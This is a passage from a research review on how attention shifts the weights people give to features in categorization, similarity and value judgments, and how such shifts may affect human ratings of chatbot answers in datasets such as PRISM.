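### Dimensions that people perceive as a whole

Psychologists call dimensions separable if people can easily attend to one at a time, as with shape and size, and integral if this is much harder, as with the hue, saturation and brightness of a colour. If attention explains why Type II is relatively easy, Type II should lose this advantage when the dimensions are integral.

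*Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996) tested how 288 students learned to classify eight colours that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. From easiest to hardest, the six category types were I, IV, III, V, II, VI. People made significantly more errors on Type II than on Types III and IV, but not significantly more than on Type V. The ALCOVE model fitted these results best with an attention learning rate of zero, and it still explained 94.2% of the variance.

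The experiment supports the theory, which predicted the reversal, but it also limits where the theory applies. People learned all six problems more slowly than in the earlier studies, so the colours may have differed from the shapes in more than one way. For example, the two hues may have been harder to tell apart in the less saturated colours. However, Type II was harder than Type IV whichever dimension was irrelevant, including hue.

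Neither experiment shows whether the accuracy and clarity of a written answer are more like shape and size or more like hue and brightness. If raters tend to perceive the two qualities as one overall impression, asking them to give accuracy more weight may have little effect.

### Where people look

Eye tracking measures part of attention without fitting a model to people's answers. Rehder and Hoffman published two eye-tracking studies of category learning in 2005. As summarized in *The Effect of Feedback on Attention Allocation in Category Learning* (Arbel, Feeley and He, 2020), people's gaze shifted during learning according to how relevant each feature was. In the second study, people looked at four features about equally at first, but by the end they looked less at the least useful one.

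*Learning-Induced Changes in Attentional Allocation during Categorization* (McColeman, Barnes and colleagues, 2014) analyses a much larger set of results, from ten experiments with nearly 600 people. Most of them sorted pictures of invented microorganisms. The features were far enough apart on the screen for an eye tracker to show which one a person was looking at. One experiment used a mouse instead, and each feature stayed hidden until the cursor was over it. In all ten experiments, people became less likely to inspect irrelevant features as they learned.

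How often people looked at features also depended on which items came up most often. In one experiment, half the participants saw two of the four categories five times as often as the other two. This half looked at features fewer times per item than the people who saw all four equally often, although the rules were the same for everyone. Instructions to be fast or accurate had less consistent effects. They made no detectable difference to how often people looked at the irrelevant feature when two features mattered, but they did in an easier task with one relevant feature.

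Attention remains selective after people have answered. *The ubiquity of selective attention in the processing of feedback* (Dolguikh, Tracey and Blair, 2021) examined what 505 people looked at when the correct category appeared alongside the item. Most of the data came from experiments in the 2014 catalogue, so the sample is not independent, but the researchers had not analysed this part of the data before. People spent less than half of their looking time on the correct answer and more on the item's features, favouring the relevant ones. After a mistake they looked for longer, but in much the same way. As they learned, they increasingly skipped the feedback without looking at any of it.

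These findings contradict the assumption in ALCOVE and the generalized context model that stored examples are complete. They also suggest that corrections may do less than a company expects if its raters read only the parts they already consider important.

### Do mistakes cause the shifts?

ALCOVE changes its attention weights in response to error, so McColeman and colleagues measured whether people's gaze changed more after wrong answers than after right ones. Their score is 1 if all the change follows wrong answers, −1 if it all follows right answers and 0 if there is no difference. The average score was between −0.02 and 0.16 in most of the eye-tracking experiments, although the median was 0.57 in one task with a simple rule. In the mouse experiment, the average was 0.23 for people who could see a feature immediately and 0.33 for people who had to wait three seconds.

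The researchers argue that a strictly error-driven process should score close to 1. That seems too demanding a test of ALCOVE, because the model's error signal can be large even after a correct guess. It would therefore also change its weights after many right answers.

Arbel and colleagues found similarly mixed results with 18 people. Wrong answers led to slightly more change in which features people looked at on the next trial, but had no detectable effect on how they divided their time among the features.

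An experiment by Blair, Watson and Meier is harder to reconcile with ALCOVE, whose weights should not change without feedback. Dolguikh and colleagues report that people in this experiment stopped receiving feedback after 24 correct answers in a row, but their gaze continued to move away from irrelevant features. SUSTAIN could explain the continued change. SEA could too, because people would save effort by dropping an unnecessary look even if it had never caused a mistake.

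### Fitted weights and brain activity

*Occipitotemporal Representations Reflect Individual Differences in Conceptual Knowledge* (Braunlich and Love, 2018) compared fitted attention weights with activity in the visual areas of the brain. The study used two existing sets of brain scans, in which 20 people sorted simple shapes and 21 sorted insects. For each feature, the researchers trained a program on some of the scans to recognize the feature's value, such as red or green, and tested it on the rest. With the shapes, the programs recognized colour correctly 54% of the time and position 91% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

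The researchers fitted each person's attention weights using only their answers. The program recognized a feature more accurately in people who gave that feature more weight. For the shapes, an increase in weight from 0 to 1 corresponded to an accuracy gain of about 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1 to 16). The relationship was similar for the insects, where the interval only just excluded zero. The relationship weakened when the researchers swapped the weights between people doing the same task, so the weights reflected differences between individuals as well as the task.

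The insect data also come closer to showing a shift in attention within one person. The same 21 people learned problems of Types I, II and VI with the same insects, and a feature that was irrelevant in one problem became the only relevant one in another. The researchers estimated separate weights for each person and problem.

The effect is small and the study can't establish its cause. People may have looked longer at the features they gave more weight, which could have made those features easier to recognize from the scans. The result is still useful because the researchers calculated the weights without the scans. If the weights were only a convenient way to fit people's answers, there would be no reason to expect them to predict brain activity.

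### Do learners find the best weights?

Nosofsky's proposal that learners move towards the best weights works well for simple problems, but less well for harder ones. Rehder and Hoffman's second study used a task with nine training items and four features. Three of the features are enough to sort every item correctly, because each member of category A has at least two of the three values typical of A, and each member of category B has at most one. People looked at the unnecessary fourth feature less as they learned, but Arbel and colleagues note that the study did not find that people allocated their attention optimally.

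In their own version of this task, three-quarters of the participants strongly favoured one of the two most useful features over the other, although they were equally useful. Which one varied from person to person. Accuracy reached only 66% by the last third of training, so many of these people were still learning. But if people can settle on different features when they are told the right answer after every trial, raters who get no such feedback may well do the same.

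Dolguikh and colleagues describe work in which Ashby and colleagues tested how people categorize items without any feedback. People tended to sort by a single dimension. They eventually found a better strategy when only one dimension mattered, but when two did, they kept using single-dimension strategies that couldn't separate the categories.

Previous learning can also impair performance. McColeman and colleagues cite an experiment by Blair and Homa in which people who trained with incomplete information developed habits of attention that made them perform worse than people with no training. Psychologists call it learned inattention when such habits lead people to keep neglecting information. This doesn't always outweigh the benefits of practice. In the 1994 study of the six problems, people made fewer errors on their second problem than on their first. The researchers had told them that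 the relevant dimensions of the two problems were unrelated, which may have helped. Familiarity with the procedure may also have helped, and could have hidden some inattention. A company that changes its rating criteria should probably tell raters which old habits to drop.

It is less clear whether people give some features more attention than they deserve. *An Eye-Tracking Study of Multiple Feature Value Category Structure Learning* (Liu, Song and Seger, 2015) tested features that appear in only one category and therefore identify it with certainty. Forty-two students sorted insects that varied on four dimensions. The dimension whose features were both unique to a category and common within it received almost half of all looks, about twice as many as a dimension whose features were just as common but not unique.

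The researchers conclude that uniqueness attracts attention beyond what typicality explains. However, the dimension that people looked at most was also the most informative. Used alone, it would point to the right category 80% of the time on average, compared with 60%, 70% and 53% for the others. If usefulness is measured as improvement over a coin toss, this dimension provided 47% of the total and received 44% of the looks, so people didn't overweight it by that measure.

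### What a fitted weight leaves uncertain

The study by Liu and colleagues also shows how much a fitted weight can depend on the choice of model. They fitted the generalized context model and a prototype model to the same answers. The generalized context model fitted slightly better, with an average squared error of 0.91 per person compared with 0.96. It gave the dimension with unique and common features a weight of 0.51, while the prototype model gave it only 0.11 and put most of the weight, 0.66, on another dimension. The small difference in fit was only a weak reason to prefer one set of weights. Eye tracking provided a better reason, because people's looks matched the weights from the generalized context model much more closely.

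The estimated weights can also depend on the model's other parameters. When Nosofsky refitted his model to the criss-cross task assuming people had no bias towards either category, the weight on angle rose from 0.80 to 0.93 and the sensitivity nearly doubled. The fit was worse, so the original estimate is more credible, but a researcher who had left out response bias would have reported a much larger shift in attention.

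A theory without attention weights sometimes makes the same predictions. In general recognition theory, a person perceives each item with some random error and categorizes it by which side of a boundary it seems to fall on. Nosofsky shows that, under common assumptions, this theory and his own model put the boundary between the categories in the same place. Doubling the weight on a dimension has the same effect as halving the variance of the errors in perceiving it. Data from sorting experiments therefore can't always show whether people care more about a dimension or perceive it more precisely.

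A weight may also be an average over judgments that relied on different dimensions. Late in the insect experiment, people looked at the most informative dimension on nearly every trial, at two others on about half and at the last on about a tenth. Liu and colleagues suggest that people checked the dimensions in order of usefulness and stopped when they had enough information. So a moderate weight might mean that a person relied on a dimension in some judgments and ignored it in others, rather than giving it moderate weight every time.

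### How quickly weights move, and how well gaze tracks them

Experiments best support the claim that attention weights depend on the task, at least for people who learn the task and for dimensions they can easily separate. The evidence comes from models fitted to people's answers, the order in which people master different problems, and their eye movements.

Attention can change quickly when the rule is simple and feedback is immediate. In the 1994 study, people learning a Type I problem made errors on only 2.5% of trials 17 to 32. In the insect experiment, people began to look more at the most informative dimension than at the others in the second block of ten trials, and less at the least informative one in the fourth. They took about 12 blocks on average to master the task. In McColeman and colleagues' catalogue, people generally became efficient at avoiding irrelevant features only after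 their accuracy had begun to level off. People may therefore keep looking at a feature after they have learned not to use it in their answers.

Gaze is more reliable for comparing dimensions across many trials than for estimating the weights behind a single judgment. In several of the catalogue's experiments, the way people divided their looking time varied as much between trials at the end as at the start, even though they looked at irrelevant features less often by then. People may also notice a feature without looking directly at it.

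## Do people's weights also shift when they judge value rather than category?

People learning categories usually see the right answer after each guess, but many preferences have no right answer. Without one, there is no set of best weights for people to move towards and no error signal to push them there.

Weights could still shift for other reasons, such as which options people see together, how a form asks for an answer, or where people happen to look. Psychologists and economists have studied all of these in judgments of similarity and value, mostly without the categorization models.

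### Similarity and the other items on the page

Similarity judgments fall between category and value judgments, because exemplar models use similarity to categorize items, but a similarity judgment has no correct answer. Medin, Goldstone and Markman (1995) point out that research on similarity and research on choice developed in parallel. Similarity research began by reducing items to a single measure, psychological distance, and choice research did the same with utility. Both fields then found behaviour that a single measure couldn't explain.

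In 1977, Amos Tversky proposed the diagnosticity principle, which is that people give a feature more weight in judging similarity when it helps them divide the items in front of them into groups. For example, being real doesn't help people sort a set of actual animals, but it does once the set includes a centaur and a mermaid.

Tversky tested the idea with drawn faces. People saw a neutral face and picked the most similar of three others. One frowned, one smiled, and the third was an extra smiling or frowning face. When two of the faces smile, people tend to group the neutral face with the frowning one because neither smiles, so the principle predicts that those two will also seem more alike. When the extra face smiled, 44% picked the original frowning face, compared with 12% when the extra face frowned. The share picking the original smiling face was 42% in the first version and 80% in the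 second.

A split vote could produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all people think a neutral face looks more like a smile and half think it looks more like a frown. If the page has two smiling faces and one frowning face, people in the first group divide their choices between the two smiles, so the frown comes out ahead even though nobody's view of the resemblance has changed. Psychologists call this a substitution effect. Asking people to rank the faces removes the effect, because a split vote can't change whether someone ranks the original frown above the original smile.

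Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, ran four preregistered replications with both questions. Two used the faces, and two used sets of countries, as in another of Tversky's experiments. In this table, positive numbers are in the direction Tversky predicted.

| Items and participants | Average change in choices | Change in rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Faces, 254 Dutch students | −2.8 points | −2.9 points |
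| Faces, 202 American online workers | 18.3 points | 17.5 points |
| Countries, 198 Dutch students | 7.8 points | −1.2 points |
| Countries, 201 American online workers | 4.4 points | 1.2 points |

Across the four studies, the effect on choices was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.43), much smaller than the effect Tversky found. The effect on rankings was 0.09 (−0.07 to 0.25). So the extra item still affected which item people picked, but little evidence remains that it changes what they find similar.

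The extra face did change how people sorted. About 80% of the Dutch students who grouped the faces did so as Tversky expected, but the similarity judgments of students at another Dutch university did not shift to match. A feature can apparently become important when people sort a set of items without becoming more important when they compare the same items.

The principle may still hold for features that people can see. Tversky's original result with faces is too large for substitution alone to explain. If everyone who picked the extra face had picked its lookalike instead, the frowning face would still have had 44% of the choices in one version and only 20% in the other. Evers and Lakens leave this possibility open, though their two studies with faces gave conflicting results.

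The surviving effect matters when raters pick the best of several answers. If three of four answers are near-copies, raters who like them divide their picks among the three, so the fourth looks better than it would in head-to-head comparisons. This can't happen when raters see only two answers.

### Choosing and matching

People can express a preference by choosing between two options, or by matching them, which means filling in a missing value that would make both equally attractive. In 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, proposed that the weights depend on which of these the person is doing. For two attributes, a simple version is

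value = w × (most important attribute) + (1 − w) × (other attribute)

with a larger w for choosing than for matching. The resulting tendency to choose whatever is better on the most important attribute is the prominence effect. One explanation is that people want to be able to defend their choices, and being better on what matters most is an easy defence.

Persson, Erlandsson and colleagues (2022), in *The prominence effect in health-care priority setting*, tested this with 1,217 members of the Swedish public and 131 international experts on health priorities. In one scenario, about 1,000 cancer patients needed one of two treatments. The first cost 1,000,000 kronor per patient and killed 1% of patients immediately. The second killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make it as attractive as the first. Later in the survey, they had to choose between the two treatments,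 with their own figure as the cost of the second. Another scenario compared a treatment for a slipped disc that paralysed 2% of patients with one that paralysed none.

Among the public, 90% chose the safer cancer treatment and 94% the safer treatment for a slipped disc, whereas people should have split about evenly if their weights had stayed the same. Among the experts, the figures were 81% and 86%. Most of the experts had worked on this kind of decision, so experience reduced the effect only a little.

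These percentages show the direction of the shift but not its size. If R is the value of the extra safety and C the value of the extra cost, the safer treatment's lead is wR − (1 − w)C. Matching makes this zero at the matching weight, so when people choose, the lead becomes

(w for choosing − w for matching) × (R + C)

Even a small positive difference in w favours the safer treatment every time, so the shift only has to be large compared with the noise for choices to be nearly unanimous.

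The design also can't rule out that people wrote down too low a price. Someone who started from the printed 1,000,000 kronor and didn't adjust far enough would see the safer treatment as a bargain and choose it without any change in weights. The analysis left out everyone whose price for the safer treatment was no higher than the cost of the riskier one. In the cancer scenario, this exclusion and other missing answers reduced the public sample from 1,217 to 660.

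Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) raise a more basic objection. In three experiments on gambles, they found that people's order of preference depended on whether they rated the gambles' attractiveness or named a buying price. The pattern fitted a theory in which people combine the information by a different rule in each task, and did not fit contingent weighting. If that is right, weights fitted to choices and to prices may summarize two different calculations, and the difference between the weights is not a shift of attention.

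Whatever the cause, the effect varies with the response format. In the experiments in *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favoured the option that was better on the main attribute most often when they chose between options or judged how strongly they preferred one. They did so least often when they matched options or named a price, and rating scales fell in between. Raters who pick the better of two answers, or mark one as "much better", are therefore giving the kind of response that most favours a single attribute. The same raters might give other qualities more weight if they scored each answer from 0 to 100.

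### Seeing options together or alone

A rater can also see two answers side by side or one at a time. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw both offered more for the 20,000-entry one. Among students who saw only one, those who saw the 10,000-entry dictionary offered more on average.

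Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but a torn cover is plainly a defect. Students who see both dictionaries can compare the number of entries, so it starts to influence the price they would pay.

A second experiment tested this explanation by measuring how easily people could judge each attribute. Another 112 students set salaries for candidates applying for a programming job that used a language called KY. One candidate had a grade average of 4.9 out of 5 and had written 10 programs in KY. The other had an average of 3.0 and had written 70 programs. On a scale from 1 (no idea how good this is) to 4 (a clear idea), students averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for the number of programs. As predicted, students who saw both candidates offered more to the experienced one, while among students who saw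 only one candidate, the one with high grades received higher offers.

In both experiments, the change between seeing the options separately and seeing them together was far too large to be due to chance. But the evidence for one half of each reversal was weak. The higher price for the new-looking dictionary when seen alone, and the higher salary for the experienced programmer when the two programmers were seen together, could each plausibly have been chance (p = 0.1). The evidence that the attributes' relative importance changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that people's preference fully reversed.

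Other experiments produced reversals too. In one by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, most people who compared two settlements preferred getting $600 while their neighbour got $800 to getting $500 each. When people saw the settlements separately, they rated the equal split higher. Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one set of dishes valued 24 intact pieces more highly than 31 intact pieces plus a few broken ones, although the larger set included the same 24. People who saw both preferred the larger set. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports similar reversals for gambles, whether people chose between them or named a selling price. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) review many such studies.

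Something similar to the dishes result could happen when people rate answers. If a developer adds several useful paragraphs and one clumsy one to an answer, a rater who sees only the longer version may mark it down, while a rater who sees both versions may prefer it. Completeness is probably hard to judge alone, because a reader often doesn't notice what is missing until another answer includes it, whereas spelling mistakes are easy to judge either way. Developers collect both single and side-by-side ratings, from people and from AI judges.

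Part of this effect comes from new information rather than a shift in attention. A student who sees the second dictionary learns something about how many entries dictionaries have. A student who already knew the usual range would learn less from the comparison, so raters who have read thousands of answers may show a smaller effect than newcomers.

Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, argues that the experiments leave open whether either way of evaluating options, side by side or separately, is reliable. A comparison can reveal an important difference, but it can also draw attention to a difference that someone who gets only one option, as most chatbot users do, would never notice.

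### Salience theory

Evaluability explains why an attribute may have little influence when people see an option alone. The economists Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer proposed a formula for which attribute stands out when people see several options, which they applied to shopping in *Salience and Consumer Choice* (2013). An attribute is salient for an option when the option's value x is far from the average value m among the options, in proportion to their size. A common version is

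salience = |x − m| / (x + m)

The weight of the less salient attribute is then multiplied by δ, a number between 0 and 1. A δ of 1 means salience has no effect.

Suppose someone is choosing between two bottles of wine whose quality is worth 30 and 20 to them in dollars. A shop sells the bottles for $20 and $10, and a restaurant adds $40 to both prices. The better bottle offers 10 more in quality for $10 more in both places, so with fixed, equal weights the two tie. With δ at 0.7, they don't:

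| | Shop | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Salience of quality (better bottle, cheaper bottle) | 0.09, 0.11 | 0.09, 0.11 |
| Salience of price (better bottle, cheaper bottle) | 0.14, 0.20 | 0.04, 0.05 |
| Value of the better bottle | 0.7 × 30 − 20 = 1 | 30 − 0.7 × 60 = −12 |
| Value of the cheaper bottle | 0.7 × 20 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 0.7 × 50 = −15 |

A buyer chooses the cheaper bottle of wine in a shop, but someone who has decided to order wine in a restaurant, where both bottles cost more by the same amount, chooses the better one. If the weights on price and quality were fixed, the added amount would cancel out and could not change the choice.

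The formula implies that a rater should notice an extra 100 words much more between answers of 100 and 200 words than between answers of 1,100 and 1,200. But it works only for attributes with a natural zero, such as price or word count. Politeness has no obvious zero, and moving the zero changes the ratio and can change which attribute is more salient. Anyone applying the theory to chatbot answers would have to decide where to set the zero for such attributes before they could predict much.

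### Looking and choosing

In the theories so far, the weights stay fixed throughout a single choice. Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, proposed a model in which the balance changes every time the eyes move. It builds on the drift-diffusion model, which represents a decision as a running total of noisy evidence. The total V starts at zero, and the person chooses the left option when V reaches 1 or the right option when it reaches −1. In the attentional version, the change in V over each millisecond is

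looking left: d × (r_left − θ r_right) + noise

looking right: d × (θ r_left − r_right) + noise

where r_left and r_right are the values of the two options, d sets the speed and θ is the discount on the option the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, looking has no effect. If θ is 0, an option contributes evidence only while the person looks at it.

The researchers tested this with 39 students, who rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The best-fitting θ for the whole group was 0.3, and the data ruled out both 0 and 1. θ averaged 0.52 when fitted to each student separately, and it varied widely between students.

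Suppose θ is 0.3, the left snack is worth 5 and the right one is worth 6. Evidence moves towards the left snack at a rate of 5 − 1.8 = 3.2 while the person looks left, and towards the right snack at 6 − 1.5 = 4.5 while the person looks right. If g is the share of time spent looking left, the average rate in favour of the left snack is 7.7g − 4.5. This is zero at g = 0.58, so a person who spends more than 58% of the time looking at the worse snack will tend to choose it. If θ is 0.52, the threshold is 64%.

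By the same reasoning, looking longer at something unpleasant should make people less likely to choose it, because looking removes the discount on its negative value. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* cites experiments that found this.

In the snack choices, attention favours a whole option rather than one attribute. *Complex economic decisions from simple neurocognitive processes* extends the idea to gambles, where attention to a payoff or a probability increases its weight in the drift. One could apply this to rating by discounting whichever attribute the rater isn't currently examining. Suppose an answer leads by 0.3 on accuracy and trails by 0.5 on clarity, and the unexamined attribute counts at 0.3 of its full weight. The more accurate answer then gains evidence on average only if the rater spends more than 73% of the time on accuracy. No experiment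 has measured this discount for written answers, so the example uses the value from the snack choices.

### Does looking cause the choice?

Existing preference doesn't seem to fully explain why people look longer at the snacks they choose. Students were no more likely to look first at the better snack than at the worse one, and in the middle of a decision they didn't look significantly longer at snacks they had rated highly. Krajbich and colleagues also simulated a model in which preference lengthens looks but looks don't affect preference. It reproduced the link between looking time and choice only by producing far more looks than the students made. The researchers still say that their data alone can't establish that looking causes choice.

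Other researchers have therefore manipulated attention. Some showed one option for longer, and others prompted people to decide while they were looking at a particular option. Both methods can shift choices towards the option that gets more attention. In *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017) found similar biases when people judged what they saw rather than what they liked. So attention might change how clearly people see an option, rather than how much they value it.

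Pleskac, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Biases Preferential Choice by Enhancing an Option's Value*, tried to separate the two explanations. Sixty-one people watched two flickering fields of dots. For half of them, each dot was worth a fixed reward, and they chose the field they wanted to be paid from. The other half judged which field had more dots on average. Just before the fields appeared, a red dot flashed for 67 milliseconds on one side or in the centre. The researchers had told everyone that the red dot meant nothing and to ignore it.

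The flash still attracted people's eyes and changed their answers. Moving it from one side to the other shifted the point of indifference by 11.0 dots in the reward task and by 8.0 in the counting task, in fields that averaged 110 to 150 dots. The difference of 3.0 dots (95% interval 1.3 to 4.7) is evidence that attention affects value as well as perception. But nearly three-quarters of the effect also appeared in the counting task, which didn't involve preference.

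The case for an effect on value is weaker than the one for an effect on choice. The researchers didn't preregister the study, and different people did each task. When they compared only people who were equally good at telling the fields apart, the difference fell to about 2 dots. "Preference" in this experiment meant little more than wanting more dots. The distinction may not matter much to a developer, though, since an irrelevant flash that changes the label is unwelcome either way.

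### What carries over to two long answers

Attention weights enter the arithmetic the same way in preference as in categorization, but they mostly shift for different reasons. People learning categories gradually shift their weights over many trials towards whatever earns correct answers, while a new layout or response format can change a preference immediately, and changing it back should undo the effect. Rating chatbot answers can involve both kinds of shift, because raters may learn weights from corrected practice answers and then apply them to questions that have no marked answer.

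| Account | Trigger | Size and reliability | Prediction for a person comparing two long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosticity | Other items change the natural grouping | Originally 32 to 38 points for faces; mostly gone once ranking removes substitution | Little effect unless more than two answers are on the screen |
| Prominence | Choosing instead of matching or scoring | 81–94% favour the main attribute at stated indifference; reliable, but the cause is disputed | The main criterion counts for more in a choice than in scores |
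| Evaluability | Seeing options together instead of alone | Can reverse a preference; found in many studies | Completeness counts for more than it would in separate scores |
| Salience theory | A large difference in proportion to the average | Depends on δ and on where each scale starts | The same gap in length matters less between longer answers |
| Attentional drift-diffusion | Where the person looks, and for how long | Unattended snacks count at 0.3 to 0.5 of their value; manipulating attention shifts choices | The answer or quality that gets more attention gains, unless it is bad |

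The predictions about prominence and evaluability probably transfer best, because they depend on the form of the question and developers already use both forms. The model of looking is harder to transfer, because people in the dot experiment decided in about a second and a half and could take in each option at a glance. Someone comparing two long answers has to read them, remember the first while reading the second, and perhaps look things up.

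Longer answers also get more attention because they take longer to read. If the model applies at this scale, that extra attention should lead raters to favour the longer of two good answers and the shorter of two bad ones. A general liking for length would lead them to favour the longer answer in both cases.

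## Do the weights of people who rate AI answers shift?

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of how people weigh the qualities of AI answers. It uses 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants typically held six conversations with chatbots, some on any subject, some about their own values and some about a controversial topic. At the start of each conversation, up to four language models answered the same prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", scored from 1 to 100.

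### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Ratings of answers to different prompts are hard to compare. If a generous rater happened to receive long answers, for example, that person would seem to reward length. Chen and colleagues avoided this by comparing only the answers that one person rated for one prompt:

rating = level for this conversation + Σ (weight × feature) + allowance for the model + allowance for screen position + error

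The level for the conversation absorbs whatever raises or lowers all its ratings equally, such as an easy prompt or a rater in a good mood. The allowance for the model keeps length from seeming to raise ratings just because better models write more. A program measured 12 features of each answer, including length, use of lists and closeness in meaning to the prompt.

Length had the largest weight. An extra standard deviation of length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower, and cautionary phrases made almost no difference. For scale, the highest- and lowest-rated answers in a typical conversation were 52 points apart.

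These weights come from short answers by old models. The median answer had 57 words, and about 13% of answers broke off mid-sentence. The weights may not hold for the long, polished answers that raters compare now.

### Different requests, different weights

The weights changed with the request. Each standard deviation of prompt length added 1.38 points to the weight on length, and controversial topics added 1.68 points compared with conversations on any subject. Together, these effects would raise the weight on length by about 3 points, more than half its overall average, for a controversial prompt one standard deviation longer than average. Controversial topics also reduced the penalty for refusals by 1.18 points and the weight on relevance by 1.43 points.

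Some of this is probably sensible, since someone who writes a detailed question may well need a longer answer. It is less clear how much happens within one person. Participants averaged about two conversations of each type, so the comparison between topics must often involve the same people. But the estimates pool everyone, so the estimate for prompt length mixes people who wrote a longer prompt than usual with people who always write long ones.

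Length may also be a proxy for other qualities. Participants saw longer answers as more informative and as covering more viewpoints. On a controversial topic, a longer answer may be more likely to cover both sides. A rater who always gave balance the same weight would then seem to care more about length when the topic was controversial. Chen and colleagues included a feature for balance, but it only counts phrases such as "on the other hand".

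### Variation between people and between conversations

To find out how much of the variation belongs to the person, Chen and colleagues let each weight vary in two ways:

weight in this conversation = average weight + this person's usual difference + this conversation's difference

The table shows the standard deviation of each difference. The unit is now the spread of each person's own ratings, so that people who use the whole slider don't dominate the results.

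| Feature | Between people | Between one person's conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Refusal language | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Lists and headings | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 0.00 | 0.16 |

On this scale, the average weight on length is 0.23. If weights follow a bell curve both between people and between one person's conversations, about 9% of people generally prefer shorter answers, but people prefer shorter answers in about 17% of conversations. The two standard deviations for length are equal, so a person's true weights on length in two conversations would have a correlation of 0.5. A liking for lists, by contrast, seems to be a stable trait.

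The right-hand column is the closest PRISM comes to measuring shifts within one person. But each conversation has only three or four rated answers, and the 12 features miss a lot, including whether an answer is true. If the longest answer contains an obvious mistake, length will seem to carry less weight in that conversation. The researchers did not test whether the shifts within a person were larger than chance would produce. They did test the differences between people, which were larger than chance would produce for five of the 12 features, including length, though a second method with fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the result for length.

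Participants whose written comments in other conversations asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. A request in the same conversation had no detectable link with the weight given to length there, although a link would be expected if such requests reflected a passing shift. This test is weak because the rules for detecting requests missed most of them.

### Why personal data add so little

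Chen and colleagues also split each person's conversations into two random halves and estimated the weights in each. The two sets of weights had an average correlation of only 0.021. This is weak evidence that raters lack consistent priorities, because each half contains only about ten ratings. Even when the researchers simulated raters who differed as much as their model implied, the correlation for length was only 0.044. The standard formula for how reliability grows with more data implies that the correlation would reach 0.5 only with about 60 conversations in each half.

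With so little data per person, personal information barely improves predictions. A model with the same weights for everyone put 65.8% of new pairs of answers in the right order. No kind of personal information added more than 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible model of the average rater added 1.11.

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *PRISM-X* by training chatbots. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants returned to compare four chatbots without knowing which was which. The researchers had trained one on everyone's PRISM ratings and another on the same ratings plus a small set of learned numbers representing each person. On a 100-point scale, people rated the first 4.3 points above the original model and the personalized one 5.8 points above it. The difference of about 1.5 points was statistically significant, but the two did not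 clearly differ when people ranked the chatbots instead.

Weights can shift even when personal data brings only a small gain. Kirk and colleagues note that a model trained on pooled ratings can still learn preferences that go with certain kinds of prompt. If most people's weights change with the request in the same way, the pooled model can learn that change, and personal data will then add little.

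### When one person's ratings and rankings disagree

People may also weigh the qualities of an answer differently when they score it than when they choose between answers, as experiments on contingent weighting and evaluability would suggest. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for single answers and separate choices between pairs of the same answers. The preferences implied by the scores disagreed with the direct choices in 58% of 500 cases. In the examples they examined, raters gave higher scores to denser answers but chose the more accurate answer when comparing the two directly.

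The 58% figure probably overstates the format's effect. Raters could call two answers equal, and the researchers counted a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement. Two labels picked at random from three equally likely options would differ 67% of the time. The study also doesn't establish that the same person gave both judgments, and different people who compared the same pair agreed only about 63% of the time.

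The format also affected which system seemed better. Bansal and colleagues built two systems that each picked answers using a reward model, the first trained on choices and the second on scores. When people judged by choosing, the first system led the original model by 11.2 percentage points and the second led it by 5.3. When people judged by scoring, the leads were 4 and 5 points, respectively.

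In PRISM-X, each person rated and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting. The highest-rated conversation also ranked first 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Excluding ties, about four out of five pairs were in the same order in both formats. So one person's preferences can reverse within minutes, but much less often than the earlier figure suggests.

There is little sign that different weights caused these reversals. Kirk and colleagues used a language model to grade the answers on several traits, and the same three predicted both ratings and rankings: specific content, flattery or easy agreement, and acting like a friend. People may simply have reversed the order of conversations they liked about equally. Raters also saw all four conversations side by side in both formats, so the experiment didn't test what happens when they see one answer at a time.

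### Is an inconsistent rater changing weights or lacking a preference?

Ghafouri and colleagues, whose repeated "Hello" ratings opened this question, propose four tests of whether a rating reflects a real preference. A rater should give similar answers when the same item comes back later, when its wording changes but its meaning doesn't, and when the options appear in a different order. The fourth test is whether a rater takes consistent positions on different items about the same value. The researchers then sort responses into four types:

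| Type of response | What lies behind it | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No opinion, but the form requires an answer | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | A misread task or a faulty form | Fix the form or screen the raters |
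| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be weak | Use it for training |

A shift in attention fits best under constructed preference, but the match is imperfect, because a genuine preference can also vary with context.

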